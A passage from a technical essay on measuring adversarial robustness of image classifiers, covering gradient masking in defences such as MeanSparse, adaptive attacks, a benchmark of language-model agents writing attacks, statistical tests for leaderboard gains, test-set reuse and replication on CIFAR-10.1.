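The warning exists because of the k-winners-take-all model, a defence that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor predictor of what a larger change would do.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy | Equivalent number of test images |
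|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% | 5,240 |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% | 1,850 |
| With 30 restarts of Square Attack | 7.40% | 740 |

AutoAttack had already removed about two thirds of the claimed robustness, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop. This suggested running Square Attack again, since it makes random changes and an image that survives one run may not survive the next. If each run had an independent 10% chance of breaking an image, 30 runs would have a 96% chance of breaking it. The additional runs, together with one restart of Auto-PGD, broke another 1,110 images.

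Even 7.40% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence. That network had also been adversarially trained, which alone would have made it far more robust, so adding the defence made it weaker.

A later entry on RobustBench failed in a similar way. It added a block that solves a differential equation (a "neural ODE") to one of Rebuffi and colleagues' models. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original model. But adversarial examples made for the original model lowered the new model's score to 64.20%. Anyone who modifies an existing model can run this transfer test with little computation, by attacking the old model and giving the resulting images to the new one. It would be a useful check on Wang's replacement of the final layer in Bartoldson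 and colleagues' model.

### Reuse on the attack side

Researchers who develop attacks reuse benchmarks too. For years they usually tested new CIFAR-10 attacks on two public models, one from Mądry and colleagues and one from TRADES. In a public ranking of attacks on the Mądry model, Croce and colleagues found the best attack only 0.03 points (three images) ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points (four images) ahead of the third. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already have overfitted to the two models.

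It is legitimate to tune an attack on the test images to measure one particular model. An adversarial example counts however many attempts it took to find, and finding it makes the measured score more accurate. But the attack that works best on that model may not be the best against others. In Croce and Hein's results, the two versions of Auto-PGD differ by 0.47 points on the model of Mądry and colleagues and by almost 34 points on adversarial interpolation. Someone who had compared them only on the first model could have chosen either one, and the wrong choice would have made the second model look much more robust than it is.

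Robustness is easier to overestimate under less familiar threat models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels, but by any amount. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, two of these attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as a stronger combination of attacks.

Researchers can also tailor defences to AutoAttack, even without intending to. If they try twenty designs and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they will favour designs that happen to confuse its four attacks as well as designs that are robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, and RobustBench invites adaptive attacks partly to counter this. Researchers should run adaptive attacks on the baseline as thoroughly as on the new defence, since weaker attacks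 make a defence look more robust.

### MeanSparse under an adaptive attack

MeanSparse is the filter whose record CIFAR-10 score did not survive a stronger attack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) place it at the activation functions of an adversarially trained model, where it works on the model's internal values, or features. If μ is a feature's average and t a threshold, it replaces each value a with

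$$h(a) = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le t,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the average is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10. If an image produces a value of 0.43 and an attacker raises it to 0.48, the filter outputs 0.40 both times, so the attack has no effect. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average matter little for classifying clean images but help an attacker a great deal.

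The filter also masks gradients. Between 0.30 and 0.50 its output is constant, so the gradient through it is zero. An attacker following the gradient therefore can't tell that raising the value to 0.51 would make the output jump from 0.40 to 0.51. Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking, tested the filter with Square Attack and designed an adaptive attack. They ran the adaptive attack on a ResNet-18, where robust accuracy was 51.56% without the filter and 53.56% with it.

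The leaderboards have since added results for the large models, from Auto-PGD combined with BPDA.

| Original model | Without the filter | With the filter, AutoAttack | With the filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

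All three apparent gains, of between one and just over two points, turn into losses. This leaves no evidence that the filter helps these models, though it does not prove that the filter makes them less robust, since every score is an upper bound. The two-point gain on the smaller network would need to be tested with an independent attack before anyone relied on it.

RobustBench does not mark either CIFAR-10 entry as potentially unreliable. It shows that warning only when Square Attack finds enough adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed, which evidently did not happen here. Reading how a defence works is still necessary when the automatic check raises no warning.

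### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so many defences are never tested with one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents built on language models could write these attacks. Each agent receives a defence's code and a description of the defence, usually the paper. It has to write a program that produces adversarial examples, and is judged by the defended model's accuracy on them.

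To collect realistic tasks, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 scientific papers and narrowed them down to 211 clearly distinct defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code for only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions, which makes a decade of claims hard to check. Some of the 46 papers had more than one implementation, so they yielded 51 tasks. The researchers added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

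| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models, both from Anthropic, do almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real defences. Much of the difficulty in breaking real defences seems to come from untidy research code rather than from the idea behind an attack. The models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence fails, since they may have run a simplified version of it or used poor settings.

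Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026. The public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Language models have improved a lot since then, so current agents could probably score well above 37%. Researchers can already ask an agent to attack a new defence before they publish it. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the defended model on the adversarial examples, but a defence that the agent fails to break still needs an expert's attack.

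## Work out whether the difference exceeds chance

Even in a fair comparison under a strong attack, one model can outscore another because the test set happens to contain more images that suit it. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are a sample, and another 10,000 from the same source would give every model a slightly different score. We can use statistics to estimate the likely size of this effect. The calculation is simple for a single score but takes more care when we compare two models or pick the best of many.

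### The margin of error of one score

If a model's true robust accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the measured score varies from one sample to another with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the 73.71% model, the standard error is √(0.7371 × 0.2629 / 10,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.86 points, each way, from about 72.8% to 74.6%. The table repeats the calculation for the same score with other numbers of images.

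| Test images | Where this number occurs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | small CIFAR-10 subset | 1.97 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | larger CIFAR-10 subset | 1.39 points | ±2.7 points |
| 5,000 | ImageNet on RobustBench | 0.62 points | ±1.2 points |
| 10,000 | full CIFAR-10 test set | 0.44 points | ±0.9 points |
| 26,032 | full SVHN test set | 0.27 points | ±0.5 points |

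RobustBench's guidelines call for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), but some papers use fewer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) used the first 500, and Croce and Hein note that some published scores they compared with AutoAttack came from subsets. A two-point gain between two papers that each used 500 images is weak evidence of a real improvement.

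The interval accounts only for chance in which images are in the test set, not for adversarial examples that the attack missed or for how the model would vary with the training seed.

### Two models on the same images

The scores of 70.69% and 71.07% each have an interval of about ±0.9 points. These intervals mostly overlap, but that does not settle whether the newer model is better, because both models were tested on the same images and an unusually easy test set would have raised both scores. The comparison depends on the images where one model withstands the attack and the other does not.

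Suppose the models disagree on D images. If they are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss that favours one model or the other, and the lead after D tosses has a standard deviation of √D images. If the newer model alone is right on b images and the older one alone on c, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

This is McNemar's test. A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The rise from 70.69% to 71.07% is a net gain of 38 images, and whether it is significant depends on how many images only one of the two models classified correctly.

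| | 300 disagreements | 600 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newer model correct | 169 | 319 |
| Only the older model correct | 131 | 281 |
| Net gain | 38 | 38 |
| Standard deviation, √D | 17.3 | 24.5 |
| z | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Probability of so large a lead by chance | 3% | 12% |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | 0.04 to 0.72 | −0.10 to 0.86 |

The gain is significant with 300 disagreements but not with 600, and the cutoff is about 375. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) recommends the closely related paired t-test for comparing competition entries. It divides the average difference in loss per image by the standard error of that average, and for right-or-wrong scores it gives practically the same z.

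The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the two scores. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,130 images, and a lead of 38 would be only 0.6 standard deviations. Real models make similar mistakes, so they disagree less often. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ordinary ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6% and found that two of them typically disagreed in this sense on 15% of images. At that rate there would be 1,500 disagreements and z would be 1.0. The 70.69% and 71.07% models have much more in common than those 66 classifiers, but they would have to agree on more than 96% of the images for the gain to be significant. Anyone with both trained models can attack them and count the disagreements, and a paper that claims a small gain should report b and c.

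The rise from 71.07% to 73.71% is significant without such a count, because a net gain of 264 images would be significant even if the models disagreed on every test image. At this level of accuracy, a gain of about 1.3 points is significant even if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

SVHN's larger test set makes small gains easier to detect, since a gain of 0.38 points amounts to 99 images. If the models disagree on 3% of the test images, z is 3.5, and if they disagree on 6%, z is 2.5, so the gain is significant in both cases.

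### The best of many variants

The paired test assumes that the researcher chose the two models before seeing their test scores. Suppose instead that the researcher tries 100 variants of a baseline and reports the one with the highest test score. How large a gain should we expect if none of the variants is better than the baseline?

Suppose all 101 models have the same true robust accuracy, any two of them disagree on D test images, and the chance variation specific to each model is independent and roughly normal. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard deviation of √D images. Each model contributes half the variance, so the standard deviation of its own chance variation is √(D/2), or 12.2 images when D = 300. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will seem to beat the baseline by an average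 of 2.51 × 12.2 ≈ 31 images, or 0.31 points.

| Variants tried | Average false gain, D = 300 | Average false gain, D = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 points | 0.27 points |
| 100 | 0.31 points | 0.43 points |
| 1,000 | 0.40 points | 0.56 points |

The best of 100 variants would pass the ordinary paired test roughly 40% of the time. Variants that differ only slightly from each other disagree on fewer images, so the false gain is smaller.

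The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 100 variants, z must then exceed 3.48 instead of 1.96. The best variant needs a lead of about 60 images if it disagrees with the baseline on 300, or 85 if it disagrees on 600. The correction is somewhat too strict when the variants resemble each other, but it requires no assumptions about how they are related.

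Blum and Hardt applied the correction to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. They compared the entry with the best public score to each of the next nine, using 8,400 test examples that were not used for the public ranking. Only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the first.

The redesigned layers gained 0.38 points, about what the best of 100 variants with no real effect would gain by chance. Selection probably doesn't explain the gain, though, because Peng and colleagues did their design work on ImageNet. The relevant number is how many variants researchers tried on the CIFAR-10 test set, and papers rarely report it.

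### When each model depends on earlier results

A list of 100 variants written down in advance is a mild form of test-set reuse. For such lists, statisticians can limit the error of every score at once. If k models are fixed before anyone sees the test images, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting this to 5% with k = 1,000 and n = 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 40,000 / 20,000) = 0.023. With 95% probability, all 1,000 scores are then within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. A million models would raise the limit only to 3.0 points, because it depends on k only through the logarithm of k.

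The formula fails when earlier scores influence later models. Blum and Hardt show how badly it fails by describing an attack on a leaderboard for a two-class problem. The attacker knows nothing about the task and submits k lists of random labels. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and submits a final one, in which each example's label is decided by majority vote among them.

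With 10,000 test examples, a random list's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the lists the attacker keeps average about 50.4%. Voting accumulates these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the vote combines about 500 lists, and the final list scores about 57% on the test set but would score 50% on new examples. Quadrupling the submissions to 4,000 doubles the inflation to about 14 points, whereas the limit for models fixed in advance would rise only from 2.3 to 2.4 points.

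In theory, this worst case grows in proportion to √(k/n). The constant of proportionality is about 0.23 for the voting attack. For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.32, and multiplying by the constant gives about 7 points.

Honest researchers can do something similar by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 measurements of random noise. The analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Testing components separately on the CIFAR-10 test set and then combining the ones that helped follows the same pattern.

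### Two ways to protect a test set

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, a program that sits between the researcher and the test set. For each model, the program compares the training score with the test score. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, and the researcher learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with some random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times before it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold to hide borderline cases. The program can safely check an enormous number of models as long as the difference exceeds the threshold for only a few of them. In the simulation, a threshold of 4 points prevented the false 63%.

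Adversarial training would exhaust the budget quickly. Robust accuracy is often tens of points higher on training images than on test images, so almost every question would exceed the threshold. The guarantee also holds if another estimate replaces the training score, and a validation score would be much closer to the test score. But the answers may still be off by 4 points, which is too imprecise to tell whether a 0.4-point difference is real.

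Blum and Hardt propose a simpler remedy, the Ladder, in which a leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. An attacker who submits random lists then learns almost nothing from most of them. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the paired difference, which is 17 images with 300 disagreements and 24 with 600. A lead of 38 images would be published in both cases, but a lead of 10 would not. When Blum and Hardt re-scored the 1,785 entries of the Kaggle competition with this version, the ranking hardly changed.

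The Ladder's possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but that guarantee covers one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which makes the Ladder a poor fit for a test set shared by thousands of research groups. Both remedies also require hidden test labels, and the labels for CIFAR-10 and SVHN have always been public. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after a round of use, which is practical for a new benchmark but too late for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

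### Why the worst case seems rare

CIFAR-10 scores have not inflated as fast as the worst case allows, or the benchmark would have been useless years ago. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore everything else they could learn from the test scores, are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Later explanations come almost entirely from work on clean accuracy.

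Mania and colleagues point out that if two models get nearly the same images right, chance affects their scores in nearly the same way, so testing the second adds little risk of an extreme score. They ran an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10 and examined the 20 it ranked highest. These models averaged 96.9% accuracy, and on average two of them were both right or both wrong on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Given this similarity, researchers could safely test at least twelve times as many models as the standard formula permits.

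Robust models may be similar too, since most leading ones are WideResNets trained in much the same way on similar synthetic images. No measurement of this appears to have been published, though the trained models needed for one are public. Even high similarity would have to offset more noise, because a score near 70% varies much more by chance than one near 97%. The standard calculation gives the largest number of models, fixed in advance, whose scores will all be within one point of the truth with 95% probability. With 10,000 images, that number is more than a million at a clean accuracy of 96.8%, but only two at a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Allowing errors of up to two points raises the number for robust accuracy to about 9,000.

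Having more classes also limits how much test set reuse can inflate accuracy. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least about m times as many submissions to get the same inflation with m classes as with two. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the same number of submissions would produce at most about a third as much inflation as with two classes (1/√10 ≈ 0.32).

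Real researchers do start with prior knowledge, which weakens this protection. Feldman and colleagues used a good model to attack the ImageNet benchmark. They concentrated on images where the model was unsure and chose only among its most probable labels, and with 5,000 submissions they inflated the score by about 3 points. They suggest counting only the difficult images and the labels that are still plausible for them. An attacked CIFAR-10 image of a cat probably has two or three plausible labels, not ten, and about a quarter of the test images are difficult even for the best robust model. The ten classes are therefore likely to protect robust accuracy less than their number suggests.

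*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence, drawn from 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows participants their scores on the public part during the competition and uses the private part for the final ranking. A model that scores higher on the public part may have adapted to it.

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In most of them, the average difference between the two scores was within two points and equally likely to be in either direction. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had a non-random split and the other four had very small test sets. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which CIFAR-10 only just meets.

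The best entries showed slightly more inflation. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, where accuracy was around 55%, the top tenth of entries scored about one point too high on the public part. Roelofs and colleagues consider this effect small. It would leave most of a 2.64-point gain intact, but it would be more than twice the gain from the redesigned layers. Their results therefore can't rule out test-set reuse as the source of a gain of a few tenths of a point.

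None of the competitions measured robust accuracy, and participants had months to adapt to a test set, whereas robustness researchers have had a decade. AutoAttack may run a model thousands of times on a single image, so researchers can run far fewer full evaluations than they could of clean accuracy, which gives them fewer chances to adapt to the test images. But they can still compare models quickly with ten-step PGD on the same images, and those results are closely related to the final score.

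### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of all five papers behind these explanations and remedies, gives a more general account in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2025). Under statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets away, but they put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers have reported CIFAR-10 results, and Hardt finds it surprising that the benchmark worked at all. He explains that it did because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracies do not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the main ImageNet designs kept their order when researchers retrained them on a deliberately different dataset.

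This is a good reason to trust a benchmark's ranking of models that are several points apart. It is a weaker reason to trust the order of adjacent models on a leaderboard, which can change with a few dozen images. Hardt also warns, with large language models in mind, that comparisons become unreliable when models have had different amounts of exposure to data like the test task. Robust CIFAR-10 models differ in a similar way, since some trained on far more synthetic data than others.

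## Repeat the measurement on new images of the same kind

The most direct way to check whether test-set reuse has inflated CIFAR-10 scores is to collect new test images in the same way and run existing models on them. If years of selection have adapted the leading models to the original 10,000 images, their lead should shrink on the new ones. Researchers have tried this for both clean and robust accuracy, and the evidence on clean accuracy is much clearer.

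### Rebuilding the test set

Recht and colleagues built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, from Tiny Images. They looked up the search term behind every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common terms for each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. The mix of terms matters because some classes contain an odd mix of images. The most common term for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would not have tested models on the same kind of images.

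Two of the researchers then repeated the original division of labour. One picked about 9,000 candidates, as the student labellers had, following Krizhevsky's written instructions and using existing CIFAR-10 images for each term as a guide. The other reviewed the candidates and threw out unclear ones. They then drew a random sample with the same mix of terms as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,021 images. They ran no classifier until the set was finished, so no model could influence the choice of images.

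They tested 30 models, nearly all with code that others had already published. The table gives clean accuracy for six of them. Shake-Shake was among the best network designs at the time, and the random-features model is a much simpler method with a single layer of random filters.

| Model | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 points |
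| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points |
| VGG-16 | 93.6% | 85.3% | 8.3 points |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| Random features, smallest version | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15 points |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13 points |

Most deep networks lost between 4 and 10 points, but no model moved more than four places in the ranking of 30. A straight line describes the relationship well:

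$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.62 \times \text{original accuracy} - 65.5\%.$$

The slope of 1.62 means that a one-point lead on the original test set became a lead of about 1.6 points on the new one.

### Why the drop does not look like adaptive overfitting

Shake-Shake with Cutout led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the original test set and by 7.8 points on new images. Adaptive overfitting should shrink such a lead, because it should hurt the winners of a long selection process most. If half of the original lead had come from adapting to the test images, it would have fallen to about 1.8 points on the new ones.

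A small distribution shift can produce this pattern without any adaptation. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of easy and hard images. Suppose that every model's error rate is five times as high on hard images, which make up 10% of the old test set and 30% of the new one. A model that misclassifies 5% of easy images then has an error rate of 7% on the old set and 11% on the new one. A model with half the error rate on both kinds of image has 3.5% and 5.5%. The ranking stays the same, but both error rates rise and the gap between them widens from 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

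The ranking alone can't rule out inflation that raised every model's score equally. Another of their experiments tests this more directly because it uses no new images. They divided the original training set into five parts and used each in turn as a test set of 10,000 images, training on the other four parts plus the official test set. If three well-known designs had adapted to the official test images, they should have scored lower on the other parts. All three scored slightly higher: VGG scored 93.5% to 94.0%, against 93.0% on the official split, WideResNet-28-10 scored 96.0% to 96.5%, against 95.9%, and Shake-Shake with Cutout scored 97.2% to 97.4%, against 97.1%. Researchers have often used training images for validation, so these parts were not completely fresh either, but there is no sign that the official test set gave inflated scores.

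Recht and colleagues also argued against some simpler explanations. The drops are several times larger than the sampling error of about 1.2 points. Retuning a VGG model for the new images raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%, which they take as evidence against a large distribution shift. That experiment is weak because the 1,010 added images are only 2% of the enlarged training set.

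*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 1,060 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, networks trained on as little as 1% of the training images and networks stopped partway through training. Nobody had selected these models for their test scores, yet they followed the same trend as the well-known designs. If selection had inflated the well-known designs' test scores, those designs would have fallen below the trend on new images.

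Miller and colleagues also tested networks trained only on ImageNet, so their training did not favour either CIFAR test set. These networks still did worse on the new images, but by less than networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part comes from the new images being harder for current networks, though not for people, who do about equally well on both sets.

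### Robust accuracy on new images

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their library of robust models using CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, a dataset that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10's ten classes. Their plot shows that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on the other two datasets, but they did not publish the slope of that relationship.

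Li and colleagues measured the relationship for OODRobustBench, a benchmark of robustness under distribution shift. They evaluated 706 models, including 396 CIFAR-10 models trained for the usual budget of 8/255. To reduce computation, they replaced AutoAttack with MM5, which is about 32 times as fast and generally gives results within half a point of AutoAttack's. They used four new test sets for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.2 is a second reconstruction from Tiny Images with different annotators, and CIFAR10-R contains drawings and other artistic renditions of objects from eight of the ten classes. They used only the ImageNet photographs from CINIC-10.

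| New test set | Slope | Intercept | 60% becomes | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | −8.59 | 40.6% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 0.61 | −2.90 | 33.7% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Average of the four | 0.64 | −6.30 | 32.1% | 38.5% |

On average, a rise from 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 becomes a rise from about 32% to 38.5% on the new images. The fitted line has a slope of 0.64 and accounts for 99% of the variation in the new scores (R² = 0.99). But this average slope is a poor guide to test-set reuse, because the artistic renditions lower it and are not the same kind of image as those in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the relevant comparisons, a ten-point gain shrinks to 8.2 or 8.8 points.

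Individual models show much the same pattern as the lines. Under MM5, Carmon and colleagues' model scored 59.80% on CIFAR-10 and Wang, Pang and colleagues' larger model scored 70.76%, a gain of 10.96 points. Li and colleagues also averaged each model's robust accuracy over the new test sets and 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, giving the two groups equal weight. By that measure the two models scored 36.74% and 44.49%. The gain was 7.75 points, about 71% of the gain on CIFAR-10, on images that were often quite different from CIFAR-10.

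### What a slope below one means

Adaptive overfitting would produce a slope below one, since the highest-scoring models lose the most points. Li and colleagues describe the pattern as diminishing returns. But the conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. On the CIFAR-10.1 line, a model at 40% loses 16 points and one at 70% loses 21, yet the weaker model keeps only 61% of its score and the stronger one keeps 70%. For clean accuracy, the measures disagree in the other direction. The best networks lost the fewest points, but some made three times as many errors as before, while the errors of the simpler networks only about doubled.

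Miller and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using the probit scale. Suppose the difficulty of images follows a bell curve and a model gets every image below its own level right. A model whose level is the average difficulty scores 50%, and one two standard deviations higher scores 97.7%. The probit of a score is this level, measured in standard deviations from the average. If every new image is half a standard deviation harder, every model's probit falls by 0.5. A model at 97.7% then drops to 93.3%, a loss of 4.4 points, while a model at 60% drops to about 40%, a loss of about 20 points.

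The table converts the two CIFAR-10.1 lines to this scale.

| Measure | Original score | CIFAR-10.1 score from the line | Loss in points | Loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97% | 91.6% | 5.4 | 0.50 |
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 85.2% | 7.8 | 0.43 |
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 72.2% | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| Robust accuracy | 70% | 48.8% | 21.2 | 0.55 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40.6% | 19.4 | 0.49 |
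| Robust accuracy | 50% | 32.4% | 17.6 | 0.46 |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 24.2% | 15.8 | 0.45 |

The losses range from 5 to 21 points, but in standard deviations they are all close to 0.5. The slopes of 1.62 for clean accuracy and 0.82 for robust accuracy therefore seem to reflect roughly the same increase in difficulty. Li and colleagues' models score from about 20% to 70%, and a constant loss of 0.49 standard deviations across that range would give an average slope of about 0.84, very close to the fitted 0.82.

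The probit scale accounts less well for the strongest models. A constant loss of 0.49 would take a model from 70% to 51.4%, but the line gives 48.8%. A rise from 60% to 70% would become a gain of nearly 11 points, compared with 8.2 on the line. The 2.5-point shortfall at 70% could come from adaptive overfitting, from training on millions of synthetic images that closely imitate CIFAR-10, or from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. A straight line with a slope below one certainly fails somewhere, because it would give a model with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only 73% on CIFAR-10.1. Fitting the robust scores on the probit scale and checking whether the newest models fall below the trend would help to separate these explanations.

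CIFAR-10.1 is also too small to check the latest gains one by one, although replication on it supports the large gains of the past decade. At a slope of 0.82, the 2.64-point rise from 71.07% to 73.71% would amount to about 44 of its 2,021 images, which would be significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 500. The 0.38-point gain from the redesigned layers would amount to 6 images, significant only if the models disagreed on 10 or fewer.

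### Possible overlap with added training images

Some robust models were trained on extra photographs from Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Carmon's group removed pictures that resembled CIFAR-10's test images, and Recht's group removed pictures that resembled anything in CIFAR-10, but neither precaution prevents the same picture from appearing in both the extra photographs and the new test images. Some overlap is likely, because both groups looked for clear pictures of the same ten classes in the same collection.

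Nobody appears to have published a count of the CIFAR-10.1 images that are also in models' extra training data. If 5% of CIFAR-10.1, about 100 images, were among a model's extra training photographs and the model did 50 points better on them as a result, its score would be 2.5 points too high. An error of that size would make the model's robustness seem to carry over to new images better than it does, which could hide adaptive overfitting.

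The indirect evidence is reassuring but weak. Li and colleagues compared two large networks from Gowal's group, one trained with extra photographs and one with synthetic images. Both did about 0.7 points better than the overall trend predicted, averaged over all the new test sets and corruptions. If overlap had added 2.5 points on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the network with extra photographs should have been about 0.6 points further ahead. For clean accuracy, Miller and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained on additional Tiny Images stayed closer to the usual trend than networks never trained on CIFAR-10.

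Anyone who has both sets of images could easily check this directly. Every CIFAR-10.1 image came from Tiny Images, so an exact search would find direct copies, and a search by content would find near-copies. Until someone does this, models that used only synthetic data from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 give the cleaner comparison.

### A test that needs no new images

New images always bring some distribution shift. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) proposed a way to look for adaptive overfitting using only the original test images. The method is meant to check clean accuracy, and its attack shifts a photograph by a few pixels, a different threat model from the usual 8/255 budget.

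Suppose a photograph could equally well have entered the test set in any of four positions, each a pixel apart, and a model misclassifies it in one of them. The model's true error rate on this photograph is 25%, but the test set contains only one position, so the measured error is either 0% or 100%. The attack moves the photograph from any of the three positions the model gets right to the one it gets wrong. Every version ends up as the same misclassified image, which counts as a quarter of an error because four positions lead to it, so the estimate is 25% whichever version was in the test set.

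In general, let x′<sub>i</sub> be the image after the attack, which leaves misclassified images where they are. Let n(x′<sub>i</sub>) be the number of neighbouring positions from which the attack would have moved to it. The adjusted error rate over m test images is

$$\hat R_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)\ne y_i]}{1+n(x'_i)}.$$

If the model is independent of the test images, the adjusted and ordinary error rates should differ only by chance. If researchers chose the model because it happened to get these images right, the ordinary error rate is too low, and the adjusted one should be higher because it also depends on the neighbouring positions. A difference too large to be explained by chance is therefore evidence of overfitting.

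Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the test on ImageNet's training images, which a trained network has certainly adapted to. Using all 1.27 million images, it detected the dependence with more than 99.999% confidence. It detected no dependence on the ImageNet test set. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was 0.96 for one VGG-16 network and 1 for a combined test of 120 ResNet-50 networks.

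These results are weak evidence that ImageNet scores are free of adaptive overfitting. The test also failed to detect overfitting to the training images when it used only as many training images as there are test images, and Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too weak. They exclude CIFAR-10 because the method assumes that a shifted picture is as likely to occur as the original, and CIFAR-10's objects are roughly centred. A version for robust accuracy would need a new derivation and more statistical power.

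### What a fresh robust test set would need

The required size depends on the gain in question. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of images is roughly

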